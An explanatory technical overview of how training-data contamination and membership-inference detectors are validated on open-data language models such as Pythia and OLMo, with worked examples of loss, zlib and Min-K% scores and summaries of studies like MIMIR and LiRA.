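# Validating Training-Data Contamination Detectors on Open-Data Models Such as Pythia and OLMo

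## Contamination, detectors and models with public training data

A large language model learns to predict text by training on a corpus of billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers then test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains text later used to evaluate it, or close variants of that text. A contamination detector scores a text or dataset by how likely it is that the model trained on it. Testing a detector requires a model whose training data is public, usually Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, or OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI.

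Benchmark scores are meant to estimate how well a model handles new questions, but if the questions were in the training corpus, part of the score may reflect recall. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, note that a few percentage points on a popular benchmark could be worth tens of millions of dollars to a developer, which gives developers a reason to ignore contamination. They also distinguish contamination with questions alone from contamination with both questions and answers. Contamination can also undermine research. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, point to work on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. If earlier training data contained the test questions, spurious rewards can work as well as true ones, and researchers then learn little about the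 training method from the experiment.

Anyone who has the training corpus can search it for benchmark text. The standard measure is n-gram overlap, the share of a text's n-token sequences that also occur in the corpus. Developers choose different values of n and different units. OpenAI used 8 words for GPT-2 and 13 for GPT-3, while Meta used 8 tokens for Llama 3. Three widely used benchmarks, PIQA, HumanEval and HellaSwag, each appear in at least two of the developers' searches that Ravaut and colleagues collected. String matching misses paraphrases, but the bigger limitation is that outsiders usually don't have the corpus to search. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues observed in *Dolma* (2024) that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed almost nothing about their corpora, not even the size, and that powerful models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, were also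 released without their data.

Contamination detectors are designed for models whose training data is secret. They work from the model's behaviour, typically the probabilities it assigns to the words of a text. Their basic task is membership inference, which means deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. But when that data is secret, outsiders cannot check a detector's answers against it. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, used their detector to estimate which of 100 copyrighted books OpenAI had included in the training data of GPT-3. They set the decision threshold with 50 books that ChatGPT appeared to have memorized and 50 first published in 2023. This procedure is sensible, but GPT-3's corpus is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can count how many of the flagged excerpts were really in it.

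Developers occasionally help researchers check whether a text was in a model's training data. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), a study of memorization in GPT-2, the researchers sent 1,800 text samples to the model's developers, who searched the original corpus for them. Relying on developers in this way does not scale well, and with a public corpus researchers can run the search themselves.

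### Pythia and the Pile

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) assembled the Pile, a corpus of 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 subsets. These include 227 GiB of filtered web pages, 95 GiB of computer code from GitHub, 90 GiB of biomedical papers from PubMed Central, 6 GiB of Wikipedia and under 1 GiB of emails from the energy company Enron. One full pass over the Pile includes the web pages once, PubMed Central twice and Wikipedia three times, so texts that all count as "in the training data" can appear different numbers of times.

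Gao and colleagues set aside two random samples, one for validation and one for testing, each with 0.1% of the data and more than 1 GiB of text. They warned that some documents might still appear in more than one split.

For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) then trained models of eight sizes on this corpus, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each size twice, once on the original Pile and once on a deduplicated copy with near-identical documents removed, which makes 16 models. The weights are public, as are 154 checkpoints per model, which are copies saved at known steps of training. A full run takes 143,000 steps, each processing 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. The team saved one checkpoint at the start, ten more during the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps after that.

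EleutherAI trained all the Pythia models on their data in the same order and published a script that reconstructs every batch. A researcher can therefore find the step at which a given document entered training and compare the checkpoints saved before and after that step.

Even when the training corpus is public, a document in it may have been used in training once, twice or not at all. The original Pile contains 334 billion tokens, but the Pythia runs stopped at about 300 billion, so the standard models were never trained on roughly a tenth of it. Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to use the batch records for this reason. The deduplicated Pile contains only 207 billion tokens, so those runs made about one and a half passes over it. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, therefore tested the deduplicated models at step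 99,000, the checkpoint closest to the end of the first pass.

*MoPe* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that adds noise to a model's weights. It gives two of these features as reasons for choosing Pythia: the clean division between training and test text, and the checkpoints, which made it possible to use each model as it was after one full pass through the training data. Later work has continued to use Pythia. For example, *Gap-K%* (2026) tests a new detector on it.

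### OLMo, Dolma and their successors

The Allen Institute trained OLMo on Dolma, not on the Pile, which is easy to forget because studies often run the same detectors on both OLMo and Pythia. A document from the Pile's test split is a known negative for Pythia, but it may well be in Dolma, since both corpora draw on Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), GitHub and Wikipedia. Researchers have to search Dolma for the document before they label it a negative for OLMo.

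Dolma contains about three trillion tokens in 4.4 billion documents, roughly nine times as many tokens as the Pile. Soldaini and colleagues drew it from six kinds of source: web pages, code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, public-domain books and encyclopedic text. Web pages make up 9,812 of its 11,519 gigabytes. In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on a two-trillion-token sample of Dolma. Here too, a document in the corpus may not have been used in training, but anyone can use the released files to reconstruct the data order and the contents of each batch.

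| Family | Report | Parameters | Corpus for the base model | Tokens processed | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | April 2023 | eight sizes, 70M to 12B | the Pile, original or deduplicated | 0.3 trillion | 154 per model |
| OLMo | February 2024 | 1B, 7B | sample of Dolma | 2 to 2.5 trillion | hundreds |
| OLMo 2 | January 2025 | 7B, 13B, 32B, plus a 1B model | OLMo 2 Mix, then Dolmino Mix | 4 to 6.6 trillion for the three main sizes | thousands |
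| OLMo 3 | December 2025 | 7B, 32B | Dolma 3 Mix, then two smaller mixes | about 6 trillion | all that the team saved |

Developers now build models in three stages, and the later families follow this pattern. Pretraining uses most of the data, mainly web text. Mid-training is a shorter stage on selected material. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, used 3.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data, more than 95% of it from the web, and used 5 to 10% of the base model's computation for mid-training. The mid-training mix adds instruction data, question-and-answer pages and a lot of mathematics. It includes the training split of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems. This is convenient for testing detectors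 because the developers deliberately included one part of a real benchmark, and the benchmark's makers had reserved another part of the same kind.

The final OLMo 2 7B model does not have a single training order. Walsh and colleagues ran its mid-training three times, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the resulting weights.

For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues kept the same sequence but added a long-context step, training on long documents, between mid-training and post-training. They released both the pools of candidate text and the mixes used for training. The pretraining pool holds 9 trillion tokens and the mix about 6 trillion, so the model may never have trained on a given document in the pool. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes these two families as the only open ones with complete access to all three stages. Pythia stops at pretraining, and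 the first OLMo adds post-training for the 7B model only.

### Three basic scores

Most detectors start from the probability p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) that the model assigns to each token in a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, based on the tokens before it. The following example uses an invented ten-word sentence, with one token per word, made-up probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
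|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| ferry | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| left | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| the | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| harbour | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| at | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| noon | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| carrying | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| forty | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| goats | 0.002 | −6.21 |

The simplest score is the average loss:

loss(x) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The log-probabilities add up to −26.24, so the loss is 2.62. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so a low loss counts as a sign that the model trained on the passage. The test goes back to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), which links it to overfitting, when a model fits its training examples better than new ones. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss (here 13.8) and gives the same ranking.

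Loss has an obvious weakness. Some text is easy to predict whether or not the model has met it. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* lists the typical false alarms, among them counting from 1 to 100 and the same phrase over and over. The remedy proposed there compares the model with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program that knows nothing about any training corpus:

zlib ratio(x) = loss(x) / zlib(x)

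where zlib(x) is the size of the text after compression. Let the ferry sentence compress to 50 bytes, to keep the numbers round. Its ratio is 2.62 / 50 = 0.052. Now take a repetitive string with a loss of only 0.9 that compresses to 15 bytes. On loss alone the repetitive string looks much more like training data. Its ratio, however, is 0.060, and since a low ratio is the suspicious one, the order flips.

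Min-K% comes from Shi and colleagues and rests on a different intuition: an unfamiliar text tends to contain a few words that surprise the model badly, while a text from the training corpus is less likely to. The score throws away the easy tokens and averages the rest:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over the E tokens that make up the least likely k% of the text

With k = 20, the value that Shi and colleagues settled on after trying 10 to 50, only "forty" and "goats" count in the ferry sentence, and the score is (−4.61 − 6.21) / 2 = −5.41. A score closer to zero points towards training data. (Duan and colleagues write the formula with the sign reversed, which changes nothing except the direction of reading.)

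Suppose training on this sentence had raised the probability of "goats" from 0.002 to 0.2 and left the other probabilities unchanged. The loss would fall from 2.62 to 2.16. The two least likely tokens would then be "forty" and "ferry", and Min-K% would rise from −5.41 to −4.26, which is 2.5 times the change in loss. Min-K% loses this advantage if training spreads its effect evenly over the words. A model trained on thousands of other sentences about ferries and livestock might also give "goats" a high probability without training on this one. None of the three formulas can distinguish a document the model was trained on from one that resembles its training data.

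### How to grade a detector

A score becomes a verdict only with a threshold, and the threshold trades one error for another. The usual summary avoids choosing one. AUC is the probability that a random seen item scores higher than a random unseen one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being the plot of correct detections against false alarms as the threshold moves.)

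For a small set, AUC can be calculated by counting the pairs in which the seen text scores higher than the unseen one. Suppose three seen texts have Min-K% scores of −4.1, −5.0 and −6.3, and three unseen texts have scores of −4.8, −6.0 and −7.2. The seen text at −4.1 scores higher than all three unseen texts, the one at −5.0 scores higher than two, and the one at −6.3 scores higher than only the text at −7.2. The seen text therefore scores higher in six of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.67. For scores such as loss, where low values suggest that a text was seen, the sign must be reversed first.

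AUC averages over every possible threshold, including thresholds nobody would use. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should instead measure how many seen items a test can identify with confidence. They used TPR at fixed FPR, which is the share of seen items caught (the true-positive rate) when the share of unseen items wrongly flagged (the false-positive rate) is held at a set level. They had false-positive rates of 0.1% or less in mind, but contamination studies more often use 1% or 5%. In the example, a threshold just above −4.8 gives no false alarms and catches one seen text in three. Allowing one false alarm in three moves the threshold to just above −6.0 and catches two. With three unseen texts, the false-positive rate can only be measured in steps of one third, and measuring a rate of 1% takes at least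 a hundred unseen texts.

Low false positive rates matter in practice because a detector that wrongly flags 5% of unseen text will report 500 questions as contaminated in a 10,000-question benchmark that the model was never trained on.

### Where the unseen text comes from

Both measures compare seen with unseen data, so their reliability depends on how the two sets are chosen. Li and colleagues describe the ideal test as a game in which a coin toss decides whether a text is drawn at random from the training corpus or from the source that the corpus came from. The detector has to guess which. Because both draws follow the same distribution, a detector that beats chance must be using information that the model leaks about its training data.

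A held-out split, such as the Pile's test split, comes closest to providing unseen text that matches the training text. It is drawn from the same source and set aside before training. Because documents are assigned to the splits at random, date, topic and format match on average. However, a held-out document can still consist largely of phrases that appear in the training text, since court opinions quote the same statutes and programmers copy the same functions. This blurs the boundary between seen and unseen text. Filtering out documents with high n-gram overlap gives a cleaner label, but the unseen texts that remain are unusually unlike the corpus, so they no longer match the training text.

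Most models come without a held-out split, so researchers use text published after the training corpus was collected as unseen examples. WikiMIA, a benchmark by Shi and colleagues, pairs 394 Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 with 394 pages about events after January 1, 2023. The later pages are reliable negatives for a corpus collected in 2022, which cannot include an article from 2023. But they also mention newer people, products and wars. This is distribution shift, a systematic difference between seen and unseen text, such as date, topic or format, that exists independently of any model. A detector can therefore score well on WikiMIA by responding to the date, and a text-only classifier can show how well the two groups can be separated without using the model. The validation of CoDeC, a more recent detector, may have a similar problem because it compares known training subsets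 with datasets published later.

Checkpoints and a known data order let researchers compare seen and unseen texts without a difference in date between the two groups. At step 50,000 of a Pythia run, the model has seen everything in the first 50,000 batches and nothing scheduled for later, provided it is still on its first pass through the data and no duplicates of the later texts appeared earlier. Because the data was shuffled, neither group is older than the other. However, the method adds another variable, how recently the model trained on a text. Duan and colleagues held this constant by taking the seen texts for each checkpoint from the 100 steps just before it.

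### Single passages and whole datasets

The examples so far have been passage-level detectors, which score and classify one text at a time. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on a benchmark may not need a result for each text. A dataset-level detector scores and classifies a whole collection, and it can succeed when passage-level detection is close to hopeless.

Averaging over many texts can reveal a difference that is too small to be useful for classifying single passages. Suppose seen texts score a tenth of a standard deviation higher than unseen ones, and both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. The AUC for single passages is then about 0.53, barely better than chance. With 1,000 independent texts in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2/1,000), or 0.045 standard deviations. The gap of 0.1 is more than twice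 the standard error, which most statisticians would call significant.

Averaging magnifies differences unrelated to training just as much. If the unseen collection is slightly newer or more technical, and this shifts its scores by the same tenth of a standard deviation, the result of the dataset-level test will be just as significant. The choice of control therefore matters more for whole datasets than for single passages.

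When a dataset-level study reports an AUC, each dataset counts as one item, however many texts it contains. With three seen and three unseen datasets, the AUC is calculated from nine comparisons, and moving one dataset from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change it by about 0.33.

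## Pythia tested on held-out text from the Pile (MIMIR)

In 2023 Shi and colleagues, among others, reported AUCs above 0.7 for detecting pretraining text, using later-dated text as the unseen data. Duan and colleagues instead compared seen and unseen text from the same source and period, using a benchmark called MIMIR that they built from the Pile's training and test splits. They ran five detectors on ten Pythia models, the original and deduplicated versions at 160 million, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. Outside computer code, almost every detector scored close to chance.

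### Texts and detectors

MIMIR covers seven parts of the Pile: web pages (Pile-CC), Wikipedia, PubMed Central, ArXiv papers, discussion threads from Hacker News, GitHub code, and math problems (DM Mathematics). The team took 1,000 seen texts from the training split of each part and 1,000 unseen texts from the test split. An eighth set has 10,000 of each from the whole Pile. The team used only documents of more than 100 words and cut them to the first 200 words, because Shi and colleagues had found that longer texts are easier to classify.

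Three of the five detectors are the loss, the zlib ratio and Min-K% with k = 20. The fourth uses a second language model as a reference and subtracts its loss from Pythia's. If the reference model had a loss of 2.90 on the ferry sentence, where the tested model had 2.62, the score would be −0.28. A negative score suggests that the text was in the training data. A sentence with the same loss under both models scores zero, however high that loss is. The fifth, the neighbourhood detector, uses a small model (BERT) to replace about 5% of the text with plausible alternatives, and compares the loss on the original with the average loss on several such rewrites. A model trained on the exact wording should have a lower loss on the original.

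A good reference model would be trained on text similar to the target model's training data but not on the same text. Such a model is hard to find because developers collect much of their data from the same web. Duan and colleagues tried eight reference models and kept StableLM-Base-Alpha-3B-v2, which performed best overall, even though its corpus overlaps heavily with the Pile. Because they chose it based on the results, the reference detector's AUCs are probably slightly too high.

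### What the n-gram filter removes

Because the Pile's splits may share some documents, Duan and colleagues filtered the unseen texts again:

1. They split each training document into words and moved a 13-word window along it, one word at a time.
2. They entered every 13-gram into a Bloom filter, a compact record of what has been entered. It never misses an entry, but it occasionally reports one that isn't there (here about 0.6% of the time). Memory limits forced them to use two such filters, each covering half of the training data.
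3. They moved the same window along each candidate from the test split and counted a 13-gram as known if either filter reported it.
4. They kept the candidate if at most 80% of its 13-grams were known.

A 200-word text contains 200 − 13 + 1 = 188 overlapping 13-grams, so it can still pass with up to 150 known ones. Changing one word in the middle changes all 13 of the 13-grams that include it.

| Unseen text of 200 words | Known 13-grams | Share | Outcome |
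|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a training passage | 188 | 100% | removed |
| Copy with one word changed | 175 | 93% | removed |
| Copy with three widely spaced words changed | 149 | 79% | kept |
| First 162 words copied, last 38 new | 150 | 80% | kept |
| Copy with every 13th word changed | 0 | 0% | kept |

The threshold is therefore lenient towards near-copies. It can also remove documents that are new, which matters more for the results. This can happen because the known 13-grams may come from many different training documents. For example, a new program that opens with a standard licence and continues with stock functions can exceed 80% even if no single training file resembles it as a whole.

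### Scores by detector, subset and model size

These are the AUCs for the largest deduplicated model, with 12 billion parameters:

| Subset | Loss | Reference | Min-K% | zlib | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.517 | 0.524 | 0.520 |
| Pile-CC | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.514 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.512 | 0.506 | 0.497 |
| ArXiv | 0.527 | 0.555 | 0.530 | 0.521 | 0.519 |
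| Hacker News | 0.518 | 0.565 | 0.533 | 0.512 | 0.515 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.485 | 0.512 | 0.495 | 0.481 | 0.475 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.660 |
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.521 | 0.515 | 0.511 |

With 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013. The loss score of 0.516 on Wikipedia could easily be chance, but the reference score of 0.579 is six standard errors above 0.5. For the whole Pile, with ten times as many texts, even the loss score of 0.513 is about three standard errors above 0.5. The detectors therefore pick up some signal, but it is far too weak for judging single passages. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the five detectors caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of the seen texts from Wikipedia, Pile-CC and PubMed Central, where random guessing would catch 1%.

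Scores tended to rise with model size, most clearly for the reference detector:

| Deduplicated models | 160M | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, whole Pile | 0.502 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.510 | 0.513 |
| Reference, whole Pile | 0.511 | 0.521 | 0.530 | 0.549 | 0.558 |
| Reference, Wikipedia | 0.515 | 0.544 | 0.565 | 0.571 | 0.579 |
| zlib, GitHub | 0.656 | 0.670 | 0.717 | 0.684 | 0.690 |

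Training text was slightly easier to detect in the models trained on the original Pile. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the reference AUC on Wikipedia was 0.639 instead of 0.579. Repetition is a likely reason, since one pass over the original Pile includes Wikipedia three times. The AUC rose from 0.559 to 0.582 on PubMed Central, which appears twice, and fell from 0.582 to 0.567 on Pile-CC, which appears once. This pattern is consistent with repeated text being easier to detect, but three subsets are too few to confirm it.

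### Why GitHub stands out

Duan and colleagues suspected that the AUC of 0.69 on GitHub came from their own filter rather than from models memorizing code more than prose. The filter removes unseen text that overlaps heavily with the training data. On average, 76.9% of the 7-grams in unseen GitHub text also occur in the training data, so the filter removes most ordinary code and keeps unusual texts, such as a Burmese news article from a repository of language resources. Pythia predicts such a text poorly because it is unusual for GitHub, so the detector correctly labels it unseen, but for the wrong reason.

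The reference detector's result supports this suspicion. Its AUC on GitHub was only 0.559, much lower than those of the other four detectors. If the unseen files are simply unusual, a second model also predicts them poorly, so subtracting its loss cancels most of the difference between seen and unseen files.

Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, in effect provide a check on the filter. They sampled 1,000 texts from the training split of each of nine Pile subsets and up to 1,000 from the test split, and they describe no n-gram filter. On GitHub, the perplexity of the first 200 tokens gave an AUC of 0.509 for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. The equivalent score in MIMIR, the loss, reached 0.678 on the deduplicated version of that model and 0.740 on the original. The two studies cut their texts at slightly different lengths, but that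 can hardly account for such a gap, and the filter is the best explanation.

### Large corpora and overlapping text

Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for the low scores elsewhere. One is that Pythia's training left little trace of any single document, because the corpus was huge and training made about one pass over it. To test this, they used 2.8-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained on C4, a corpus of web text. Each model was trained on 55 billion tokens in total, but some made one pass over a large sample and others made up to 14 passes over a smaller one. The AUC rose roughly in line with the number of passes. More passes also meant fewer distinct documents, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of corpus size. In another model family, SILO, the scores on Hacker News rose with repetition and then levelled off, while those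 on DM Mathematics fell.

The other explanation is that held-out text often overlaps with the training data. The average 7-gram overlap with the training split was 32.5% for held-out Wikipedia text, 39.3% for ArXiv, 41.0% for PubMed Central, 62.3% for court opinions and 72.8% for DM Mathematics. If a third of a passage's phrases appear elsewhere in the training data, the model's loss on the passage will resemble its loss on a training document.

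To test this, the team drew new unseen texts with at most 20% 7-gram overlap and left the model and the seen texts as they were. The AUCs of the 12-billion-parameter deduplicated model rose sharply:

| Subset | Loss, original set | Loss, low overlap | Reference, original set | Reference, low overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.579 | 0.677 |
| Pile-CC | 0.516 | 0.574 | 0.582 | 0.644 |
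| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.780 | 0.559 | 0.595 |
| ArXiv | 0.527 | 0.787 | 0.555 | 0.715 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.878 | 0.559 | 0.615 |

These numbers fit the overlap explanation, but the new unseen texts no longer match the seen ones, so they would be harder for a model to predict even if it had memorized nothing. The team acknowledged this and advised against building benchmarks this way. A fairer test would also restrict the seen texts to those that overlap little with the rest of the corpus. Without that restriction, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 0.506 to 0.780 on PubMed Central reflects training. Text-only classifiers, which other researchers later ran on MIMIR, address part of this question. MIMIR scores in later papers are hard to interpret without knowing which unseen texts were used.

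Publication date has a similar effect. When the team replaced the unseen Wikipedia texts with articles created from August 2023 onwards, the average overlap fell to 13.9% and the reference AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The Min-K% threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of these new articles wrongly flagged 10.3% of the Pile's own held-out Wikipedia text. A detector calibrated on recent articles would therefore have about ten times the expected false positive rate on older ones.

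Overlap does not explain the whole effect of date. The highest AUC was 0.723 with ArXiv papers from August 2020 as unseen text and 0.795 with papers from June 2023, but average overlap fell only from 22.7% to 20.5%. Duan and colleagues suggest that newer topics, references and dates account for the rest of the increase.

### Changing a few words

Contamination includes close variants of a test question, so a useful detector should still flag a text after slight changes in wording. Duan and colleagues took training texts from ArXiv and Wikipedia and replaced 1, 10 or 25 tokens with random ones. They applied thresholds that wrongly flag 1%, 5% or 10% of ordinary unseen text. The loss detector flagged none of the altered texts at any of these thresholds, even with only one token changed.

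That result is surprising enough to need replication. If a random token has a probability of one in ten million, it adds about 16 to the total loss, or 0.06 to the average over 250 tokens. Disruption to the following words would add somewhat more. But ordinary passages differ by much more than this. In Fu and colleagues' data, typical ArXiv texts range from about 1.4 to 2.4 in average loss on the largest Pythia. A shift of 0.06 should leave many of the texts with the lowest loss under the threshold.

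The results for smaller changes are more credible. BERT replaced 5% of the tokens in ArXiv training texts with plausible alternatives. At a threshold that flags 10% of unseen text, the loss detector flagged 2.5% of these altered texts and the reference-model detector flagged 4.0%. For full paraphrases by GPT-4, which kept the facts and changed the style, the figures were 0.5% and 1.7%. Both detectors therefore flagged rewritten training text less often than text the model had never seen. This is a serious weakness for detecting benchmark contamination, since a question may enter a corpus through a forum post that rewords it.

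### Later tests on Pythia and OLMo

Fu and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on contamination detection and tested three of the assumptions behind them. The first is that a model gives higher probability to text from its training data, which they measured with perplexity and Min-K%. The second is that a model memorizes some of the tokens in such text, which they measured by the share of tokens that were among the model's 5, 15 or 25 most likely predictions. The third is that a model's next-token predictions are more certain on such text, which they measured by the entropy of its top predictions, meaning how evenly the probability is spread over them.

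Fu and colleagues computed these scores on seven of the eight Pythia sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The AUC for each subset, averaged over all the scores, was between 0.473 and 0.521. AUCs for single scores ranged from 0.442 to 0.539, which is unremarkable given that some subsets had a few hundred unseen texts or fewer. The scores did no better on larger models. This does not contradict MIMIR, where AUC grew most clearly with model size for the reference detector, which Fu and colleagues did not test.

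The most instructive part of the study mixes subsets. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia has an average perplexity of 2.8 on seen GitHub text and 2.9 on unseen GitHub text, compared with 13.7 and 14.3 on web pages from Pile-CC. Perplexity barely changes with whether the model was trained on the text, but it is nearly five times higher on web pages than on code. It therefore looks like an excellent detector when the seen texts are code and the unseen texts are web pages, but ranks them the wrong way round when the two are swapped.

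Tests on OLMo gave similar results. In a preliminary test on the first OLMo models, Duan and colleagues used held-out text from Dolma's sources. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the loss AUC was 0.481 on Wikipedia, 0.516 on C4 and 0.463 on Reddit. Training on a text should not make it harder to predict, so a score well below 0.5 probably reflects some other difference between the training text and the held-out text. Fu and colleagues tested OLMo 2 7B on nine subsets of AlgebraicStack, a collection of mathematical code, and found average AUCs between 0.49 and 0.53. OLMo 2 could still have trained on a held-out file that also appeared in another source of code, which would push the AUC towards 0.5.

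Fu and colleagues also tested the same scores on a medical model after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialized dataset. The perplexity of the first 200 tokens reached an AUC of 0.994 on one of the model's tasks but only 0.589 on another. The scores can therefore detect training data when training has a strong effect on the model.

### What 128 reference models can detect

When these detectors are used on Pythia, a verdict on a single short passage is nearly worthless, and "not seen" is no evidence that the passage was absent from the training data. It is unclear whether Pythia retains almost nothing specific to most documents or retains something that these simple scores cannot detect.

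Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, tried to separate these possibilities with LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. LiRA takes much more computation because it requires many reference models, each trained on a random half of a large pool of text. Each passage in the pool is therefore in the training data of about half the models. The researcher collects the passage's loss under the models trained on it and under those that were not, fits a bell curve to each group, and checks which curve better fits the passage's loss under the model being tested.

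Suppose the ferry sentence has an average loss of 2.60 in models that trained on it and 2.70 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. A loss of 2.62 in the tested model is 3.3 times as likely under the curve for models that trained on the sentence as under the curve for models that did not. LiRA estimates how much training on this particular sentence changes its loss, while an off-the-shelf reference model can only measure how hard the sentence is in general.

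Hayes and colleagues did not test Pythia. They trained their own models, with the architecture of GPT-2, on C4. Each model read its data once, with about 20 tokens per parameter, and they used 128 reference models for each test:

| Parameters | 10M | 85M | 140M | 302M | 489M | 604M | 1,018M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

So models retain a modest but detectable trace of text they were trained on once, at least at this scale, though the AUC does not rise steadily with size. When the team instead kept the amount of data fixed, training text was easier to detect in larger models. The Pythia models match this second setup, since all sizes train on the same corpus. The smallest in MIMIR was trained on well over a thousand tokens per parameter and the largest on about 20, which may partly explain why the larger ones gave higher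 scores.

The method takes too much compute for most users. The whole study took more than 4,000 training runs. A single test of the 140-million-parameter model requires training 128 reference models on 2.8 billion tokens each. That is about 360 billion tokens in total, more than EleutherAI used for a full Pythia run. Testing the largest Pythia in the same way would require training 128 more models with 12 billion parameters each.

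Even then, individual verdicts would be unreliable. In a pool where half the texts were training data for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be training data actually were. Hayes and colleagues also repeated the training with different random seeds and found that many verdicts on single texts were statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. An AUC of 0.68 can hide this because it averages over texts that are fairly easy to classify and texts whose verdicts depend on randomness in training.

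Detection AUC rose substantially when models trained on the same data more than once. For a 44-million-parameter model trained on its data once, the AUC was 0.620. When the team halved the dataset and trained the model on it twice, keeping the total number of tokens the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. In a separate run with 140 million parameters, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. This supports Duan and colleagues' first explanation, and it limits what MIMIR results can show about benchmarks. MIMIR samples documents at random, most of which appear in the corpus once or a few times. A popular test question may appear on dozens of web pages, so a detector that fails on the typical Pile document could still detect it.

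## Checking the comparison text itself: text-only classifiers and splits by training step

A detector's score says something about training only if nobody could tell the seen texts from the unseen ones without the model. WikiMIA, in which Shi and colleagues paired Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 with pages about events from 2023 onwards, fails this test badly. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, separated the two groups almost perfectly without using a language model at all. Their text-only classifier caught 94.7% of the seen pages at a false-positive rate of 5%. The best published detector, Min-K%++, caught 43.2% at the same rate. (Min-K%++ is a variant of Min-K% that first compares each token's log-probability with the average and spread over the model's whole vocabulary.)

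### How to guess without the model

The simplest method Das and colleagues tested needs no training. It extracts every date from a page and labels the page as seen if the latest date falls before 2023. This rule identified 52.3% of the seen pages at a 5% false-positive rate, more than Min-K%++ did.

The classifier that reached 94.7% counts words:

1. It turns each text into a list of word counts and ignores word order, hence the name "bag of words".
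2. A learning algorithm receives the counts for 80% of the texts, along with the correct labels, and works out which words point to which group.
3. The classifier scores the remaining 20%, and the researchers calculate AUC or TPR from these scores exactly as they would for a detector.

The last 20% of the texts has to stay out of the classifier's training because some combination of words will always single out the texts it was trained on. Some of the datasets were small, so Das and colleagues pooled the results of ten such runs.

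A single word can be enough for a respectable score. In a made-up example, "2023" appears on 60% of the later, unseen pages and 2% of the earlier, seen pages, and a page scores 1 if it lacks the word and 0 if it has it. A random seen page then scores higher than a random unseen page 58.8% of the time and ties 40.4% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.79. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in real data in *SoK*, a review of the field. Their word-count classifier reached an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA and relied most on years, such as 2014, 2022 and 2023.

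This doesn't prove that Min-K% or its successors respond to dates. A detector would score well on WikiMIA whether it recognized training text or only old news, so a high score doesn't show which it recognized. Das and colleagues describe detectors that lose to a text-only classifier as performing "worse than chance", which is a little harsh, since the classifier learns from labelled examples and a score like Min-K% doesn't. But beating the classifier wouldn't prove that a detector recognizes training text either, because a language model can pick up differences in style or subject that word counts miss.

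The problem matters because much work relied on such data. Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new detectors tested on seen and unseen texts collected after the model's release. When they ran five recent ones on MIMIR, leaving out GitHub, with the 6.9-billion-parameter deduplicated Pythia, none did significantly better than chance.

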